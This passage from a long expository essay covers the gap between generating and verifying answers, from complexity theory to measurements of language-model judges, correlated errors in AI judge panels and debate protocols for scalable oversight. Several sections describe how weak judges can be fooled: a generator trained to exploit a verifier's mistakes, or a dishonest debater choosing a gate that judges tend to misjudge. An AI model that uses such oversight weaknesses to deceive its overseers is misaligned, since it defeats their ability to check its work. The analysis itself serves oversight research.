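The two lists always agree if C is right, and differ with probability at least 1/2 if C is wrong. Suppose AB and C differ in row i, column j. Then the difference between the two lists at position i is a sum in which the random bit rⱼ has a nonzero coefficient. Whatever the other random bits are, at most one of the two values of rⱼ makes that sum zero. The chance that twenty independent runs all miss an error is therefore less than one in a million, and those runs take 60 million multiplications. The gap is a factor of about 330 for a single run and about 17 for twenty.

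The test has been proved reliable, but the size of the gap is unproven because nobody has shown that multiplying tables takes anything like n³ steps. Strassen found a method in 1968 that takes about n^2.81 steps. Aaronson's 2017 survey gives 2.373 as the best exponent known by then, and some computer scientists conjecture that the true exponent is 2. If they are right, the gap would grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

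Fine-grained complexity is the study of exponents like these. Suppose a client wants to turn one text of n characters into another with at most k insertions, deletions and replacements. Checking a proposed list of edits takes about n steps, while the standard method for finding one takes about n². For texts of a million characters, finding the list therefore takes about a million times as many steps as checking it. Backurs and Indyk showed in 2015 that n² is essentially the best possible if a strong form of ETH is true. Under that form, the time needed for satisfiability with n variables approaches 2ⁿ as clauses get longer. According to Aaronson, some researchers are trying to disprove it, and nobody knows how to derive such precise running times from P ≠ NP alone.

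A polynomial gap can still be enormous. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees wants a team of six who have all worked with one another before. Checking a proposed team means looking up 15 pairs. There are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible teams, and checking them all at a billion teams a second would take about 16 days. Theorists call this the k-clique problem, here with k = 6. For any fixed k, the number of teams grows no faster than nᵏ, which is polynomial, and the problem becomes NP-complete only when k is part of the input. Yet the number of teams here is more than 2⁵⁰, so being in P does not by itself explain why a task's gap would be modest.

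A sensible manager would start with one person and look only at that person's past colleagues. If everyone has 20 of them, she has 1,000 × 15,504 combinations to consider, or about 16 million. She can skip most of the possible teams because she can reject a team before she has finished assembling it.

### Checking unfinished work

Suppose an answer has ten parts and the generator gets each part right one time in ten, independently of the others. It needs about 10¹⁰ tries if it can test only the finished answer, but about 100, or ten per part, if it can test each part before starting the next.

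*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result for language models. If only finished answers are tested, the compute needed depends on the factor by which the model's probability for a whole right answer is too low. With a perfect test at every step, it depends on the corresponding factor for a right next step, multiplied by the number of steps. For an answer of H steps, the whole-answer factor can be as large as 2ᴴ even if no step's factor exceeds 2, so testing every step can take exponentially less compute.

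Without such a test, producing a suitable string can be as hard as this suggests. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) gives a task for which any method of producing a suitable string of D bits must query the model at least 2^(D−1) times on average. In another of its examples, a fast program can check any finished string, but producing one that passes is NP-hard.

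These are theorems, but they require a test that determines whether unfinished work can be completed, which may be as hard as completing it. Checking that the work contains no error so far isn't enough. In the client's formula, setting x and z to false broke no clause, but the formula could no longer be satisfied.

For satisfiability, testing whether an unfinished assignment can be completed is as hard as finding a complete one, up to a polynomial factor. The oracle that the client questioned earlier was a perfect test of this kind, and she used it to find a complete assignment with one question per variable. Aaronson shows that if P = NP, this search-to-decision reduction works for every problem in NP. The reduction also turns any fast, perfect test of unfinished assignments into a fast algorithm for 3SAT, so no such test exists if P ≠ NP.

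*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) contains a similar result for step-by-step arguments. If there is only one right next step at each point and few symbols to choose from, an efficient discriminator that also rejects valid steps that don't lead to the conclusion gives an efficient generator. The generator can try each symbol and keep the one that passes. In other settings, the discriminator can be fast even though producing the argument is not.

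Real tests of unfinished work make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate. In the ten-part example, suppose the test passes every right part and also 5 per cent of wrong ones. A part that passes is then right with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69 per cent, and all ten parts are right only 2.4 per cent of the time. If the generator also has a reliable test of the finished answer, it can start again whenever that test fails, and it needs about 2,800 tries at individual parts on average. That is 28 times as many as with a perfect test of each part, but still millions of times fewer than 10¹⁰.

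Subtler errors also cause problems. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example using strings of the letters a, b and c, where all strings without a c are equally good. The test slightly overrates each step ending in a, so a generator guided by it still avoids c but produces too many a's. If the test's error is 1 per cent, this bias becomes substantial at around 10,000 letters. The researchers address this by letting the generator erase steps as well as add them. They prove that for a broad class of test errors, this stops the damage from growing with the length of the answer.

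How often everyday work allows reliable checks along the way is an empirical question. A programmer can test a function before she writes the next one, and a cook can taste the sauce. The supply contract is harder to check in parts, because the definition on page 12 and the schedule on page 180 may each look fine alone even if they conflict.

### Universal search and its constant

There is a single algorithm that turns any fast test into a nearly optimal search. Levin's universal search runs every possible program at once, gives shorter programs a larger share of the time, and tests whatever they output. It stops at the first answer that passes. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the bound

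T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

where T_U(x) is the time universal search takes on the question x, A is the best program for the task, T_A(x) is A's own running time and ℓ(A) is A's length in bits. The factor 2^ℓ(A) comes from the small share of time that a program as long as A receives. It does not depend on x, so as questions get larger, universal search keeps pace with the best program up to a constant factor.

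If P = NP, universal search would already find satisfying assignments in polynomial time, without anyone having to discover a cleverer algorithm. But its constant factor makes it useless in practice. If the best program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, the constant is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹.

Complexity theory usually ignores constant factors because they stop mattering as n grows. But for a client who wants one contract, n is fixed, so the constant determines how much computation the search takes. The theorem therefore doesn't make everyday gaps small, but it does show why some searches can take more computation than others, since a generator that already has most of a good program needs to search only for the rest.

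### Work that somebody can do

As mentioned earlier, people don't attempt searches that look hopeless, which limits the gaps they see. A forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, or 4.8 million minutes. If checking a piece of work takes at least a minute, the gap for anything one person has finished can't be much above 2²². A million people working together for their whole careers would raise that limit only to about 2⁴².

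Larger gaps show up as things nobody has done. One of Aaronson's examples is a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. Such a program would be easy to check, but nobody has any idea how to find one, so nobody thinks of it as an unfinished task. Cryptography is the main exception, because the person who sets the problem starts from the answer. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes creates a factoring problem without having to solve it.

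Experimenters can also avoid the bias by choosing a task because it is hard. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained a small language model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Deciding whether a network has such a cycle is NP-complete. The model learned to tell real cycles from false ones almost perfectly on new networks, but it produced no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on. This large gap in accuracy reflects what one model had learned and is not evidence about the best possible algorithm.

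I find the selection explanation persuasive, but it is an informal observation and hard to test, since it concerns tasks that people never tried.

Training also matters, because much of the search for a good answer may have happened before anyone asked the question. A lawyer who drafts a contract in a week draws on years of study and clauses that other lawyers refined over decades. A language model similarly draws on its training data. If past experience lets a generator describe the right program in 40 bits instead of 1,000, the constant in universal search falls from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

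Achille and Soatto prove an idealised version of this. They show that the largest speed-up a universal solver can gain from training on a dataset D satisfies

log(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where h is the solution and I(h : D) is the number of bits of information it shares with the data, measured by the lengths of the shortest programs that produce them. Each shared bit can halve the search time. They also show that the speed-up cannot exceed 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the process that produced the data, so data from a very simple source can save little time.

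On this account, a trained model has a modest gap because most of the computation was already done in training. If the model answers a question correctly one time in twenty, rejection sampling closes the gap in about twenty tries on average, but that count leaves out the computation used in training. The theorem holds for universal solvers in a mathematical model, and it is a conjecture that it also explains the gaps in actual language models.

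### What a theory would have to predict

A satisfactory theory would predict the size of the gap for a given task and generator before anyone measured it. It would explain why reviewing a paper takes perhaps a hundredth of the effort of writing it rather than a billionth, and predict how that ratio changes as the generator improves. It would also identify in advance the tasks where checking is harder than generating. No established theory does this, though several papers from 2025 and 2026 make a start.

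*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes what it calls an informal argument that generating involves searching a vast space while evaluating does not, and that the difference is larger for creative work because the result has to be both good and new. The paper adds that whether such search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question. Answering that question, however, would not give the size of the gap for short stories. Requiring novelty can also make evaluation harder, since confirming that a story is new may mean comparing it with everything already written.

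*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by how verifiable they are. It links P with fully verifiable tasks and NP with tasks that become verifiable once some missing context is supplied, where that context serves as the witness. The paper cautions that this is not a formal equivalence. Even an exact classification would not determine the size of the gap. Multiplying tables and finding a team of six are both in P, but the gap is about 17 for multiplying tables and about 10¹⁵ for finding the team by brute force.

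There may also be more than one kind of gap. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates gaps in factual knowledge from computational ones. In its experiments with invented facts, a robust gap appeared only within a certain range of exposure to the data. A model that cannot recall a date is not obviously failing at a search, so explanations based on the computation that search requires may not apply. The paper also describes two recent theories of how the gap changes during training. According to one of them, repeated self-improvement makes generation and verification converge.

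Achille and Soatto come closest to a quantitative prediction, because their theorem gives a formula for how much time training can save. But no algorithm can compute the shared information in that formula, since it depends on the lengths of shortest programs. They also assume that a reliable way to score answers is available from the start. They acknowledge that most real problems require learning at least part of the scoring method from data, and they leave that case open.

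## Gaps measured in language models

No established theory predicts how large the gap will be for a given model and task, so researchers measure it. The discriminator again picks the best of several answers to each question, but it may now be a different model from the generator. They compare the accuracy of its picks with the accuracy of a single answer and of a perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever there is one.

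Suppose a model answers ten questions four times each. On three questions all four answers are right, on four questions only one is right, and on the last three none are. A single answer is right 40 per cent of the time, since (3 × 1 + 4 × ¼)/10 = 0.4. A perfect selector scores 70 per cent. A discriminator that finds the right answer on two of the four mixed questions scores 50 per cent, 10 points above a single answer and 20 points below perfect selection.

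Researchers use the name "generation-verification gap" for both differences. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the gain, which Saunders and colleagues called D − G. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the shortfall. A better discriminator therefore widens the gap as the first paper defines it and narrows the gap as the second defines it.

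The gain also depends on how accurate the generator is. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, estimate the gain from rejection sampling with unlimited tries. This gain is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Suppose a discriminator accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 17 points. If the generator is right 90 per cent of the time, the gain is only 5 points.

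Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gain, which divides the gain by the distance from a perfect score. In this example it is 43 per cent for the weaker generator and 53 per cent for the stronger one. So whether the gap narrows as models improve can depend on the measure used.

### Early results with critics

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested five language models of increasing capability. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. They added four tasks that a program could mark: adding six-digit numbers, satisfying small 3SAT formulas, putting words in alphabetical order and answering reading-comprehension questions.

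Using the discriminator to choose between two answers gave better results than taking a single answer, except on tasks a model could not do at all. Using the critic to choose also helped. The critic did worse than the discriminator on summaries and 3SAT but better on addition and reading comprehension. The 3SAT result is odd, because a wrong assignment always violates at least one clause and the critic only has to name it.

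On summaries, the difference between discriminator and critic stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a discriminator might recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often have flaws, without identifying any particular flaw.

The critiques helped reviewers find flaws. Reviewers working alone found them in 54 per cent of the model's summaries, and those who saw eight model-written critiques found them in 78 per cent. To check that the critiques weren't just making reviewers fussier, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with deliberate flaws. Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 27 per cent of the time alone and 45 per cent of the time with critiques. The critiques hardly changed the share of reviewers' objections that the summaries' writers considered valid.

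Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. This also makes the gap measurements on summaries less reliable, because human labellers decided which summaries were good.

### Scale, subject and who checks whom

Song and colleagues took 128 answers per question from base models of many sizes and had each model score its own answers. Base models have learned to predict text but have had no further training in following instructions or reasoning.

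On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers, even though they got some of the problems right. With some scoring methods, such as reasoning in words before giving a mark out of ten, the relative gain rose steadily with pre-training compute, but the gain in percentage points showed no such trend.

Filtering improved no model's accuracy on trivia questions by as much as one percentage point, although the largest model in the Qwen-2 family answered 41 per cent of them correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against.

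On 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model was right 9 per cent of the time with single answers and 26 per cent after filtering. The three smaller models gained nothing, apparently because they could not check answers reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen mathematical checking during pre-training but not sudoku checking. Solving sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but there are only 288 valid ways to fill a 4 × 4 grid, so a program could try them all.

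The most important results for oversight come from pairing different models. A more capable discriminator produced a larger gain for the same generator, but the gain for a given discriminator shrank as the generator became more capable, since its mistakes were harder to detect. A weak model checking a strong one sometimes produced no gain.

Repeatedly training a model on the answers it had accepted produced almost no further gain after two or three rounds, and this number was about the same for large and small models. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in a large batch, possibly because they had been rejecting rare correct answers.

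Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. The strongest reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers. This may be because they already check while solving, so a separate check adds less. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73 per cent from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1 to 2 per cent from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

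Counting phrases cannot show that the checking helps, though. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of this apparent checking had little effect on the final answer.

Models in Lu and colleagues' tests were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own. A discriminator from a different family usually gave a larger gain, and the gain was largest when the two models' solutions were least alike. So a strong reasoning model may have almost no gap when it checks its own answers but still be useful for checking another company's model.

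Gains were larger for mathematics problems, sudoku and 3SAT than for questions about science, social science or everyday knowledge. Gains were also smaller for matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. Freivalds' test can check a product faster than redoing the multiplication, but it saves little on small matrices, and a model that doesn't use it has to multiply them again.

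### Recognising facts

*Mind the Gap* found almost no gap on trivia, but *The Future of Facts* found a clear one on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The researchers trained eight open models on 150 of these facts. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the old ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

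Changing a fact had a different effect. After training on a new answer, the models gave it instead of the old one when asked an open question. But they still confirmed the old answer, as well as the new one, when asked whether it was right.

The researchers then asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 about stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor confirm the least documented facts. They could confirm but not state facts that were better documented, and they could do both for facts that were documented better still. Stock prices reached that last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it.

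The two papers' results are compatible because their tests differ. *The Future of Facts* gives a model a candidate answer and asks whether it is right, while Song and colleagues had each model choose among its own answers. A model that recognises a fact but can never produce it has a large gap on a yes-or-no test but gains nothing from filtering its own answers, which never include the correct one. A yes-or-no test also has a higher baseline, since random guessing scores 50 per cent when half the candidates are false.

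### Combining weak discriminators

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to reduce the shortfall by combining many unreliable discriminators. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy of several ways of choosing among these answers. The unweighted average uses ten discriminators, and Weaver, their own method, uses 33.

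| Method | Accuracy | Gain over one answer | Shortfall from perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 68.4% | – | 23.5 points |
| Generator checks itself | 66.9% | −1.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Unweighted average of discriminators | 69.1% | 0.7 points | 22.8 points |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 3.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 19.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Perfect selector | 91.9% | 23.5 points | – |

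Taking the most common answer requires no discriminator, yet it beat both self-checking and the unweighted average. The unweighted average did poorly because it gives bad discriminators the same weight as good ones.

Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate discriminators. It has the right answers for only 1 per cent of the questions, so it estimates each discriminator's accuracy mostly from how often the discriminators agree. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and suppose discriminator i accepts a right answer with probability aᵢ and a wrong one with probability bᵢ. If discriminators i and j make their mistakes independently, both accept an answer with probability

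p aᵢ aⱼ + (1 − p) bᵢ bⱼ

The researchers can count how often this happens without knowing which answers are right. With enough pairs of discriminators, they can estimate all the unknown accuracies.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because Lu and colleagues found that similar models tend to accept similar mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report diminishing returns from adding discriminators, since discriminators share biases on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver still fell 9 points short of a perfect selector. It struggled on a harder mathematics set because few of the generated answers were right.

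Lucky guesses inflate the perfect selector's score, since it gets 100 tries and three of the four question sets are multiple choice. A more serious limitation for oversight is that nobody had trained the generator to get high scores from Weaver. As with the lawyer's contracts, such training would reward the generator for finding answers that Weaver wrongly accepts.

### When the test is wrong

These measurements also require someone to know which answers are right. For software, that usually means writing tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model's fix counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests.

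OpenAI audited 138 of these problems in early 2026, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. In 2026, OpenAI also found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems.

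A test that rejects correct repairs understates the generator's accuracy. It also marks a discriminator wrong for accepting those repairs, so it distorts both sides of the measured gap. If used in training, it would teach a model to avoid some correct solutions.

Part of the difficulty is that writing a test is itself a generation task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that language models silently leave out some answers when they list the acceptable ones. A model writing a test has to think of every acceptable answer without being shown any, whereas applying a finished test only requires judging the answer given.

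### Proofs waiting for a reader

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. This test is unusually reliable, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary prose, and translating one into Lean can be a lot of work.

In February 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's attempts at the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. These came with Lean proofs, at a computing cost of roughly $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved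 ten open problems*.

In October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the results without them could contain errors. If a specialist needed a week for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years.

The August results cost about $200 each in computing. If the October results cost a similar amount, paying a specialist to check a prose proof could easily cost more than producing it, leaving out the cost of training the model. That would reverse the gap in cost between producing and checking.

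### The task or the training

A measured gap may come from the task itself, as one would expect with sudoku, or from a shortcoming in the model's training. A model trained to solve problems but not to check solutions may check poorly even when checking is easy.

The distinction matters for oversight because a gap caused by training may disappear in the next model, while one caused by the task should appear even in models with very different training. Lu and colleagues' results fit the task explanation, since mathematics and logic gave larger gains than factual questions across several model families. The results on invented facts fit the training explanation better, because the gap opened and closed with exposure to the data while the task stayed the same.

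To test the effect of training directly, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right. They then had every copy judge solutions from a different model. The table shows how often the judgements were correct.

| Model size | Before this training | After training to solve | After training to check |
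|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the smallest model to solve problems barely changed how well it checked solutions, while training it to check them improved its checking by 17 points. The task was the same in both cases, so much of this model's weakness at checking came from its training. The copies trained only to check also became about as good at solving as the copies trained to solve. Averaged over six sets of problems, their solving accuracy was 1.5 points higher for the smallest model, 1 point higher for the middle one and half a point lower for the largest.

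For the largest model, both kinds of training improved checking by about the same amount, so the shortcoming may fade as models grow, but three models from one family aren't enough to tell. The method also needs a reference answer for every problem, to show the model which of its judgements were correct. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks that have no reference answers, so developers could not use this method to correct poor checking there.

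## What it means to amplify a gap

Even without reference answers, developers can try to improve their existing judge's performance. Researchers use "amplification" for at least three such improvements. A protocol can make the judge right more often about the same questions, reduce the work she needs to settle them, or let her settle kinds of problems that she could not settle alone with any feasible amount of work. Cryptographers also speak of amplifying hardness, which means making a problem harder to solve without changing the judge.

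### Asking the same question many times

Suppose a lawyer judges whether a contract is fair, and each verdict she gives is right with probability 0.6, independently of her other verdicts. A majority of three verdicts is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Of 101 verdicts, 60.6 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so the majority goes wrong only when the count falls about two standard deviations short. In general, if each verdict is right with probability p > ½, the majority of n verdicts is wrong with probability at most

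e^(−2n(p − ½)²)

The error falls exponentially with n, but slowly when p is close to one half. If a judge is right 51 per cent of the time, it takes about 10,500 verdicts for the majority to be right 98 per cent of the time. This result goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) identifies it as the source of the hope that panels of AI judges will be reliable.

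The probability p has to exceed one half on each particular question, not just on average. Suppose the lawyer's verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time on four contracts in five, and 20 per cent of the time on the fifth, which has a well-hidden loophole. On average, she is right 60 per cent of the time. But a majority of 101 verdicts is almost always right about the first four contracts and almost always wrong about the fifth, so taking more votes cannot raise her accuracy above 80 per cent.

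Freivalds' test for matrix products has no such ceiling, because for every wrong product, each run has at least a one-half chance of catching the error, and fresh random bits make the runs independent. Nothing similar makes the opinions of people or models independent.

### Votes that fail together

If 101 judges all make the same mistakes, their majority is right 60 per cent of the time, exactly like one of them. Real panels fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is then roughly

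n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel.

Kohli asked nine language models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The formula behind this estimate gives a limit of 2.6, however many similar models are added. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as the best single model, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

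Better models still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern across many more models and finds that more accurate models share more of their errors.

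A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model voting. When 15 models answered questions for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time and the best single model 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

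However, the number of effective votes does not determine a panel's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, which doubled its effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised its accuracy only from 90 to 91.5 per cent. The three-company panel, with only 1.4 effective votes, scored 93.3 per cent.

People's errors may be less correlated than models' errors in some tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But in its complexity-theory agenda, AISI warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated across judges and over time, so hiring more lawyers may not expose a loophole that lawyers tend to miss.

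### Less work for the judge

A protocol reduces the judge's work if that work grows more slowly than the computation she is judging. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this work by the number of bits she has to read.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the output of a circuit with a million gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value does not follow from the values of its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes 20 bits, and the three values Alice wrote for the gate and its inputs, which take one bit each. These 23 bits are enough for the judge to decide who is right.

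This works because a circuit whose gates are all correct has a correct output. If Alice's output is wrong, at least one gate is wrong, and an honest Bob can name it. If Alice has been honest throughout, Bob has no wrong gate to name. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, so making the circuit a thousand times larger raises that limit by only about ten bits.

A judge can read much less of a debate and still settle the same range of problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a debate of polynomial length can settle a problem with a polynomial-time judge, another debate can settle it with a judge who reads only on the order of log n bits, where n is the size of the input.

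Her error rate does not fall either. The verdict on the million-gate circuit now depends on one gate, so a judge who is right about that gate 60 per cent of the time is right about the circuit 60 per cent of the time. With only one gate to check, she can ask 101 colleagues to look at it and take a majority vote, which helps if their mistakes are independent. However, a dishonest Bob can pick a gate that most judges get wrong, and then the vote makes the verdict worse.

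### More problems within reach

Let C be the class of problems that a judge can feasibly settle alone. A protocol widens her reach if it lets her settle a larger class C′. For a polynomial-time judge, C is P, and debate lets her settle all of PSPACE, which is larger than P if P ≠ NP. A single prover can also let her settle all of PSPACE if she has no human oracle to consult.

"Settle" here means what the blog post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* calls "accessing" a complexity class. A proposal accesses a class if the judge has a polynomial-time strategy under which every optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly. The judge relies on the answer because she knows that the model is optimal. If one counts only the answers she could verify herself, the post notes, debate reaches no further than NP.

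A commenter on the post objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P if the usual conjectures hold. Real models could then not play optimally, so safety arguments that assume optimal play would not cover them. Another commenter replied that complexity classes are only an analogy for what people and models can do. For example, he can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability is NP-complete, and he cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P.

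The reply justifies using the analogy for intuition, but it does not make the theorem a guarantee about trained models. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise calls it tempting to conclude that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, but argues that oversight research should focus on what models can learn.

### Fifty problems instead of one

One could also try to widen the gap by making generation harder instead of helping the judge. The direct product of a task consists of several independent instances, and a solver succeeds only if it gets all of them right. A solver that is right 90 per cent of the time gets 50 instances all right with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, while checking 50 answers takes only 50 times as long as checking one. With 500 instances, the probability falls to about 10⁻²³, and checking takes only ten times as long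 as with 50. The direct product therefore appears to turn a small gap into an exponential one.

However, a solver that can check its own answers can use rejection sampling, retrying each instance until an answer passes. If every try has a fresh 90 per cent chance of success, the solver needs 1/0.9 tries per instance on average, so it solves all 50 in about 56 tries. Generating and checking both take about 50 times as much work as they do for one instance, so the ratio between them has not changed.

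Direct products make a task much harder only if retrying doesn't fix the solver's failures. If one instance in ten is beyond the solver however often it tries, its chance of solving 50 instances is about 0.5 per cent. The theorems therefore assume that no efficient solver, including one that retries, succeeds on a single instance more than 90 per cent of the time. Andrew Yao proved the first such theorem for inverting a function that is easy to compute. *Uniform Direct-Product Theorems* (Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2008) restates the classical version for circuits, in which a yes-or-no function that is somewhat hard on average for small circuits becomes much harder for slightly smaller circuits to compute on many independent instances. Each theorem starts with a task that is already somewhat hard, so it cannot establish that a gap exists.

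### Puzzles that only their maker can check

The known proofs of Yao's theorem require that the solver can quickly test a candidate answer. Canetti, Halevi and Steiner removed that requirement in *Hardness amplification of weakly verifiable puzzles*. In a weakly verifiable puzzle, a program produces a puzzle p together with check information c, and the solver sees only p. A fast test V(p, c, a) decides whether an answer a is right.

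One example is the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. The text has few plausible readings, so checking a reading is typically about as hard as producing one. But the website made the text by distorting a word it already knew, so it can check any answer immediately.

A bot that reads nine pictures in ten correctly can't use the 56-try method, because it can't check which of its readings are right. It could still read the same picture many times and take the most common result, if its mistakes vary from one reading to the next. So the theorem again assumes a limit on every efficient solver, including one that combines repeated readings. If no efficient solver can solve a single puzzle with probability noticeably above ε, then none can solve all of n independent puzzles with probability noticeably above εⁿ.

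To prove it, suppose that some program did better. To solve a new puzzle, we could mix it with n − 1 puzzles we made ourselves, whose check information we therefore have, and run the program repeatedly until it got all of ours right. We would then submit its answer to the new puzzle. Either that answer is right with probability at least about ε, or there is some puzzle that, placed first, makes the program unusually good at the other n − 1. In the second case, we keep that puzzle in place and repeat the argument with one puzzle fewer. We never need the new puzzle's check information.

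Canetti and colleagues also describe puzzles that even their maker cannot check, for which solving many is no harder than solving one. Each puzzle is a bit, 0 or 1, sealed in a digital envelope. A correct answer consists of n − 1 other sealed envelopes that, together with the first, contain an even number of ones. A solver with one puzzle can do no better than chance, assuming that nobody can turn a sealed envelope into a new one with related contents. A solver with n puzzles can answer each one by submitting the other n − 1. If the n bits contain an even number of ones, every answer is right, and otherwise every answer is wrong. The solver therefore gets all n puzzles right half the time instead of one time in 2ⁿ. Its errors all occur together, as they do for the 101 judges who all make the same mistakes.

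### Harder generation or better judgement

A lawyer with one supply contract to review gains nothing if the generator must write 50. She already had trouble judging the first one, and an honest generator will also find it harder to write 50 good contracts than one.

Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets make the same point in *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems* with the example of a website that uses picture tests to keep out bots. Suppose people pass a single test 90 per cent of the time and bots pass it 60 per cent of the time. If the website demands 50 right answers out of 50, it keeps out the bots but also nearly all the people. The researchers propose accepting anyone who scores above a threshold between the two success rates.

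| Rule | People who pass | Bots that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, read correctly | 90% | 60% |
| 50 pictures, all correct | 0.5% | 1 in 10¹¹ |
| 50 pictures, at least 38 correct | 99.9% | 1.3% |

The figures in the table assume that each bot reads every picture separately. The theorem covers every efficient strategy and shows that the bots' chance of passing still falls exponentially with the number of pictures, but the proven rate is slow. With these success rates and a threshold of 75 per cent, the theorem guarantees that fewer than 1 per cent of bots pass only when the test has about 15,000 pictures.

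Repetition is useful for oversight when the hard task is fooling the judge. In an interactive proof, a dishonest prover has to find messages that make the verifier accept a false claim, and finding them can be treated as a puzzle. Canetti and colleagues show that if an efficient prover can fool the verifier with probability at most ε in an exchange of up to three messages, then running n copies in parallel cuts the judge's error to about εⁿ. But Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor had already shown that with as few as four messages, parallel copies may leave the chance of successful cheating unchanged, for the same reason as in the sealed envelopes example.

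### Which gaps anyone can prove

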